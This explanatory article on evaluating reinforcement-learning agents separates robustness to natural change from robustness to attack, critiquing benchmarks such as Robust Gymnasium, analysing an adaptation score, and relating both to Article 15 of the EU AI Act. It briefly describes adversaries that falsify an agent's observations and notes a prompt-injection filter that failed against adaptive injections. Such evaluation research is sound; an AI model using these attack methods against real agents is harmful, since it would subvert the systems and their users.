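A developer who tests an agent on renamed tools learns little about how it handles planted instructions. Published evaluations often call both kinds of result "robustness", and readers may then credit an agent with a strength that nobody tested. Five errors recur:

- calling random noise an attack
- taking success against a fixed set of disturbances as evidence of security
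- changing the environment once and claiming robustness to continuing change
- judging a defence against attackers only on natural changes
- averaging the results of unlike disturbances into one score

### Robust Gymnasium

Robust Gymnasium, the 2025 set of test environments by Gu and colleagues, defines attacks and natural changes separately but often mixes them up in its experiments. Its "disruptors" act on the agent's observations (including the rewards it sees), its actions or the environment, in four modes:

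| Mode | What happens | Disruptors that can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Random disturbance | Noise from a fixed distribution is added | All |
| Adversarial disturbance | An opponent picks disturbances to lower the agent's reward | All |
| Internal dynamic shift | The robot's own body changes, such as the length of its legs | Environment |
| External disturbance | The workspace changes, for example through wind, friction or a second robot arm that gets in the way | Environment |

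The last mode already combines two kinds of cause, since the wind blows the same way whatever the robot does, while the second arm is there to interfere with the robot.

All four modes share one objective:

max_π E[Σ r_k(s_k, ã_k)], given π and the disrupted environment

Here ã_k is the action after any disruption. The formula uses the true rewards rather than the altered ones the agent may see, which is sensible. But it treats the disruptors as a fixed part of the environment while the developer looks for the best policy, which suits wind and sensor noise. An attacker would respond to a new policy with new disturbances, so the objective would also need a minimum over the attacker's choices. Gu and colleagues mention that one can view the adversarial mode as a two-player game, but their objective leaves out the second player's choice.

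The labels in the experiments add to the confusion. Gu and colleagues describe Gaussian noise on a robot's observations and actions as an "adversary attack", and use "attack" for changes to a robot's shape as well. They also say that they introduce "adversarial attacks" by varying gravity and wind. In one of these tests, gravity follows the rule:

gravity = 14.715 + 4.905 · sin(0.5 i)

The counter i increases during training, so gravity swings between its normal strength on Earth and twice that. The formula doesn't depend on the robot's policy, so the robot would meet the same gravity if it had learned to walk differently. This is therefore a changing environment without an attacker.

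### What the Robust Gymnasium tests found

The noise tests are informative as tests of robustness to noise. In these tests, PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, scored 5,751 without noise on Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot. The table gives the other scores as Wibowo and colleagues list them.

| Where the noise was | Standard deviation 0.10 | Standard deviation 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
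| Observations, during testing only | 901 | 616 |
| Actions, during testing only | 3,790 | 3,072 |
| Rewards, during training only | 6,812 | 6,351 |

Noisy observations lowered the robot's score by at least 84%, and noisy actions lowered it by 34% to 47%. Wibowo and colleagues caution that the size of the disturbance may depend on where the noise is added, even when the standard deviation is the same. The reward figures measure something different, because they come from comparing policies that learned from noisy rewards and then ran without noise.

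One experiment comes closer to an attack. A language model receives the robot's current state and its last two rewards, and returns a slightly false state when the reward has risen. These false states harmed PPO on the four-legged robot Ant more than uniform noise from the same range did, and they did more harm when introduced every 100 steps than every 500. The language model responds to what the robot does, but its prompt contains no information about the policy and no record of which earlier changes worked. An attacker trained against this robot could probably do much more damage.

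Gu and colleagues suggest a scale of difficulty from "random attack" (easy) to "adversarial attack" (hard). But an agent that passes the hard test might still fail the easy one, since training against tiny hostile changes left Korkmaz's Atari agents vulnerable to a change in brightness.

Gu and colleagues also tested ATLA, which trains an agent against a learned attacker that falsifies its observations. Their test had no attacker. A robot arm had to open a door whose distance and handle height varied together from one attempt to the next. ATLA did worse than RSC, a method designed to cope with misleading correlations. The result suggests that ATLA is a poor choice for moved doors. But no score on this test, good or bad, could show whether ATLA withstands false observations, because the robot sees the door correctly wherever it is.

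The moved doors were also present during training. Gu and colleagues call this "in-training" evaluation and used it for all their comparisons of robust, safe and multi-agent algorithms. It measures how well an algorithm learns in a varied environment. But the agent has already practised under the test conditions, so the results don't show how it would cope with an unfamiliar change. Only "post-training" tests, in which the disturbance first appears after training, can show that.

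Most methods still performed poorly. OMPO, an algorithm for shifting dynamics, did much worse when gravity and wind varied than when they were constant. In the safety tests, the algorithm CRPO got worse quickly under noise, while the related PCRPO maintained its performance and sometimes did better with noise than without. Gu and colleagues ran each experiment only three to five times, so small differences between methods may be due to chance.

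A common framework is still worth having. Earlier researchers usually tested their own method on five to nine tasks they chose themselves, which makes the methods hard to compare. The one earlier benchmark dedicated to robust reinforcement learning had six tasks and covered only changes in the environment. Robust Gymnasium has over 60 tasks, and its interface lets any algorithm act as the adversary. A researcher can therefore change a robot's friction and train an attacker against the robot in the same simulator, which a fair comparison of the two goals requires. Clearer labels and separate results would fix most of the confusion without a new benchmark.

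### Old attacks and single jumps

Stanton and colleagues noted in 2021 that researchers usually test a defended agent against the same form of attack it was trained on. A secure agent must pass such a test, but passing is little evidence of security. For example, the filter PIGuard stopped every fixed injection but not the adaptive ones. A fixed set of attacks is more useful for checking that an update hasn't brought back an old weakness.

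For each test in *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Shifting Dynamics During Deployment*, Stanton and colleagues multiplied all the robot's masses, or all its friction values, by one number and kept them fixed. The title could lead a reader to expect robots whose bodies change as they move. They describe lower friction as a stand-in for contacts that gradually wear smooth.

This shortcut is reasonable for their robots because the policies were frozen and had no memory. A robot whose feet wear down slowly would perform at each level of wear about as well as in a test fixed at that level. The shortcut fails for an agent that learns or remembers, because its performance also depends on how fast conditions change and on what it learned before.

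A test with many environments may not include continuing change. Run and Ding point out that a program that generates thousands of mazes tests non-stationarity only if something changes while the agent still carries its earlier experience. An agent might also pass by always favouring its latest data, without working out what had changed. They recommend testing with stale context and returning conditions, shuffling the order of the agent's context, and removing the rewards that followed the change. If the agent does just as well without those rewards, it wasn't using them to adapt.

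Stanton and colleagues trained with an adversary but tested only on natural shifts, which fits their purpose. However, their results, like RARL's scores with new masses and frictions, are not evidence that the robots can resist an attacker.

### What an average hides

To compare robots over a range of masses, Stanton and colleagues plot the score at each mass and measure the area under the curve. They prefer this to using the lowest score because a wide enough range will include masses at which every robot fails, which would give all the robots the same low score.

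The average score is a good way to compare robots when no attacker controls their mass. Suppose one robot scores 100 at four masses and 0 at a fifth, while another scores 70 at all five. If each mass is equally likely, the first robot is better, with an average of 80. But an attacker who can add weight to the robot will pick the fifth mass every time, and then the first robot scores 0 while the second still scores 70.

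An average over noise and attacks is even harder to interpret. RobustRLlib's score for disturbed observations averages results under three kinds of noise and two strengths of attack. An agent that scored 90 under each kind of noise and 15 under each attack would average 60, the same as an agent that scored 60 under all five. Averages can mislead even without an attacker. AgentPerturb's overall figure, for example, combines 12 kinds of altered input that differ widely in how much harm they do.

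### Three learners and five changes

Wibowo and colleagues ran an experiment that shows how much depends on what changes. An agent had to reach a goal on a 30 × 30 grid with ten obstacles, seeing only the cells around it. They trained three standard algorithms: DQN, which learns the value of each action and reuses stored experience, and A2C and PPO, which adjust the policy from recent experience. After episode 250 they changed one thing and let the agents keep learning until episode 400. There were five versions of the change:

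- The agent started from the right side of the grid instead of the bottom.
- The obstacles began to move one cell per step.
- The penalty for each move rose from 0.0001 to 0.1, while the reward for the goal and the penalty for hitting an obstacle fell from 10 to 1.
- The agent's view shifted by one cell in both directions.
- The program rounded the numbers it used to choose actions.

The table gives each algorithm's "shift adaptation score", which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher for agents that perform well after the change and recover quickly. Each score is an average of five runs.

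| What changed | DQN | A2C | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting position | 0.449 | 0.716 | 0.569 |
| Dynamics | 0.837 | 0.446 | 0.386 |
| Rewards | 0.657 | 0.605 | 0.544 |
| Observations | 0.530 | 0.578 | 0.733 |
| Execution of the policy | 0.756 | 0.736 | 0.777 |

DQN ranked first when the obstacles moved and last when the view shifted, while PPO did the reverse. Averaging each column gives 0.65 for DQN, 0.62 for A2C and 0.60 for PPO, which would make DQN look the most adaptable even though it did worst on two of the five changes. Some of the gaps are small compared with the variation between runs, so the exact order in each row is less certain than the overall pattern.

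Published results for robots that work from camera images show a similar pattern. Wibowo and colleagues reanalysed RL-ViGen, a benchmark of visual changes. In tests with a simulated robot hand, a method called PIE-G succeeded 60% of the time after large colour changes but only 16% after a large change of camera position. Another method, SGQN, succeeded 32% of the time after the colour changes and 51% after the camera change.

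Wibowo and colleagues also classified the tests in 11 earlier studies. None of the tests changed how the agent observes the world or executes its policy. However, the sample was too small and informal to represent the field.

### The parts of the adaptation score

The score combines success rates, which run from 0 to 1, with the time the agent takes to recover. Z_before and Z_after are the average success rates in a period before the change and a period of H episodes after it. Z_min is the lowest success rate after the change, Z_end is the rate at the end, and T is the number of episodes the agent takes to reach a chosen target after its low point. Then:

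Z_mix = Z_after + [(1 − Z_after) / (2 − Z_after)] · (Z_before − Z_after)

Score = √(Z_mix · Z_end) / [1 + (T / H)(1 − (Z_end − Z_min))(1 − Z_end)]

The numerator rewards good performance after the change, and the denominator penalises slow recovery. T is zero if the agent didn't need to recover, and equals H if it never reached the target. DQN's success rate averaged 0.958 before the obstacles started moving and 0.804 afterwards, with a low of 0.660 and a final rate of 0.912. It took an average of 91 of the 150 episodes to recover. Putting these figures into the formula gives about 0.84.

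Good performance before the change raises Z_mix, so the score can rank an agent that got worse on average above one that did not. Suppose two agents have the same record after a change, with an average success rate of 0.5, a low of 0.3 and a final rate of 0.7, and neither reaches the target. If the first had a success rate of 0.9 before the change and the second had 0.5, the first scores 0.56 and the second 0.50.

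The recovery target also matters. Wibowo and colleagues set it at 0.90 for every algorithm, but PPO's success rate before the change was only about 0.73, so PPO could return to its old level and still count as unrecovered.

Immediate loss compares the last result before the change with the first one after it. In the grid experiment it was never worse than 0.02, even for DQN with a shifted view, whose success rate later fell to 0.168. This is because each reported rate was an average over the last 50 episodes, so one new episode could lower it by at most 1/50, or 0.02. To measure immediate loss properly, researchers would have to pause learning and run many test episodes right after the change.

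Wibowo and colleagues advise reporting these measurements alongside the score, together with a control run in which nothing changes. The control matters because PPO was still improving at episode 250. PPO's success rate rose from 0.734 to 0.807 after the program began rounding numbers, but it would have been higher without the change.

The experiment changes conditions only once per run, so it can't show whether the agents would keep up with repeated changes. If conditions changed every 60 episodes, an agent that needed 91 to recover might never catch up.

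### What each claim needs

The table lists what an evaluation should report for each claim. If an agent is meant to meet both goals, its evaluation should cover both columns and report the results separately.

| | Robustness to change | Robustness to attack |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | What changes, by how much and on what schedule, and whether the agent receives notice | The threat model: what the attacker wants, knows and can alter, by how much, and when it acts |
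| Test | Changes that match the claim, including repeated or gradual ones if the claim covers them | Adaptive attacks, designed after the defence was finished and with knowledge of it |
| Main results | Immediate loss, recovery time and dynamic regret | The agent's worst result under any attack tried, and a certificate if there is one |
| Effort and failures | The share of runs that never recovered | How many attacks the testers tried and how much computing power they used |
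| Control | The same agent with no change | The same agent with no attack, and with random disturbances of the same size |

Run and Ding would also report whether the changes appeared in training and whether the agent's context carries over from one set of conditions to the next. Without these details, a reader can't tell whether the agent adapted to the changes or had already seen them.

Without measuring dynamic regret, researchers can't conclude from OMPO's lower score that it adapted badly, because stronger gravity may slow even the best possible policy. In a simulator, they can estimate the best attainable score by training a new agent for each condition. This takes a lot of compute, and the new agent may fall short of the true optimum, so the estimated regret can be too low.

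Random disturbances are a useful control for an attack because they show how much of the damage comes from targeting the agent. If noise of the same size does nearly as much harm, the agent has a general weakness that should be fixed first. In Wang and Liu's kitchen game, for instance, placing objects at random was enough to cause most of the loss.

A report on how the delivery agent handles change might read as follows. Snow lowers Route A's reliability from 0.9 to 0.6 for 100 days, without notice, while Route B stays at 0.7. The agent's on-time rate immediately drops by 0.3. The agent moves to Route B after 15 days and returns to Route A 20 days after the snow clears. Its dynamic regret is 15 × 0.1 + 20 × 0.2 = 5.5 deliveries.

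A report on attack would instead describe a rival that can block one road on up to 100 mornings, sees which way the van turns before acting, and has practised against the agent's current policy. It would then give the lowest number of on-time deliveries the agent made against any such rival. Neither report can replace the other. A third test, with the rival active during the snow, would show whether an attacker can exploit the agent while it is adapting.

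### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

European law already makes a similar distinction. The European Commission's *Article 15* page gives the AI Act's requirements for the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of high-risk AI systems. Paragraph 4 requires these systems to be as resilient as possible to "errors, faults or inconsistencies" in the system or its environment. Backup and fail-safe plans are one way to achieve this. Paragraph 5 covers unauthorised third parties who exploit a system's vulnerabilities to alter its use, outputs or performance. The threats that providers must address where appropriate include poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components and inputs designed to cause mistakes.

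Paragraph 4 requires providers of systems that keep learning after they go on sale to remove or reduce the risk of what the Act calls feedback loops, where biased outputs influence the system's later inputs. The delivery agent could enter such a loop without any attacker if it wrongly decided that Route A is slow and never tried it again.

Lawyers and engineers don't always use the Act's words the same way. The Act treats the measures in paragraph 5 as cybersecurity, but *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) uses "robustness" for a system's ability to keep working when people try to get round its safeguards, and discusses non-adversarial robustness elsewhere. *Towards Assuring EU AI Act Compliance and Adversarial Robustness of LLMs* (2024) follows the paragraphs more closely, assigning errors and faults to paragraph 4 and adversarial and poisoning attacks to paragraph 5. It also notes that other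 parts of the Act require the instructions for use to describe robustness and cybersecurity, with their limitations.

The two paragraphs don't match the two goals exactly. A shift in customers' tastes is neither an error nor a fault, though it may fall under the general requirement in paragraph 1 that a system perform consistently throughout its lifecycle. A rival who blocks a road is a third party affecting the agent's performance, but it is debatable whether a roadblock exploits a vulnerability in the system.

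A safety team can keep the goals apart without testing every system for both. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024) divides "lack of robustness" into malicious attacks and natural variation, such as sensor noise. In its track detector example, the developers may argue that attacks are not relevant to the intended use, but experts in safety, AI and the application must approve the argument. The detector still has to cope with the difficult conditions in its specification. The team then has a record of why nobody tested for attacks, which a single robustness score would not provide.

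Article 15 does not yet apply, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), published in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026, amended the AI Act to postpone the rules for high-risk systems. The law firm Cuatrecasas writes in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* that the new dates cover sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which include Article 15. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline with updates to October 2026, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I.

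Article 15 also requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and methods for measuring robustness. Technical standards would give providers a more definite way to show that they comply, but the European standards bodies have missed two deadlines for them. By October 2026 they had published only one standard, on quality management, and the rest were still in development.
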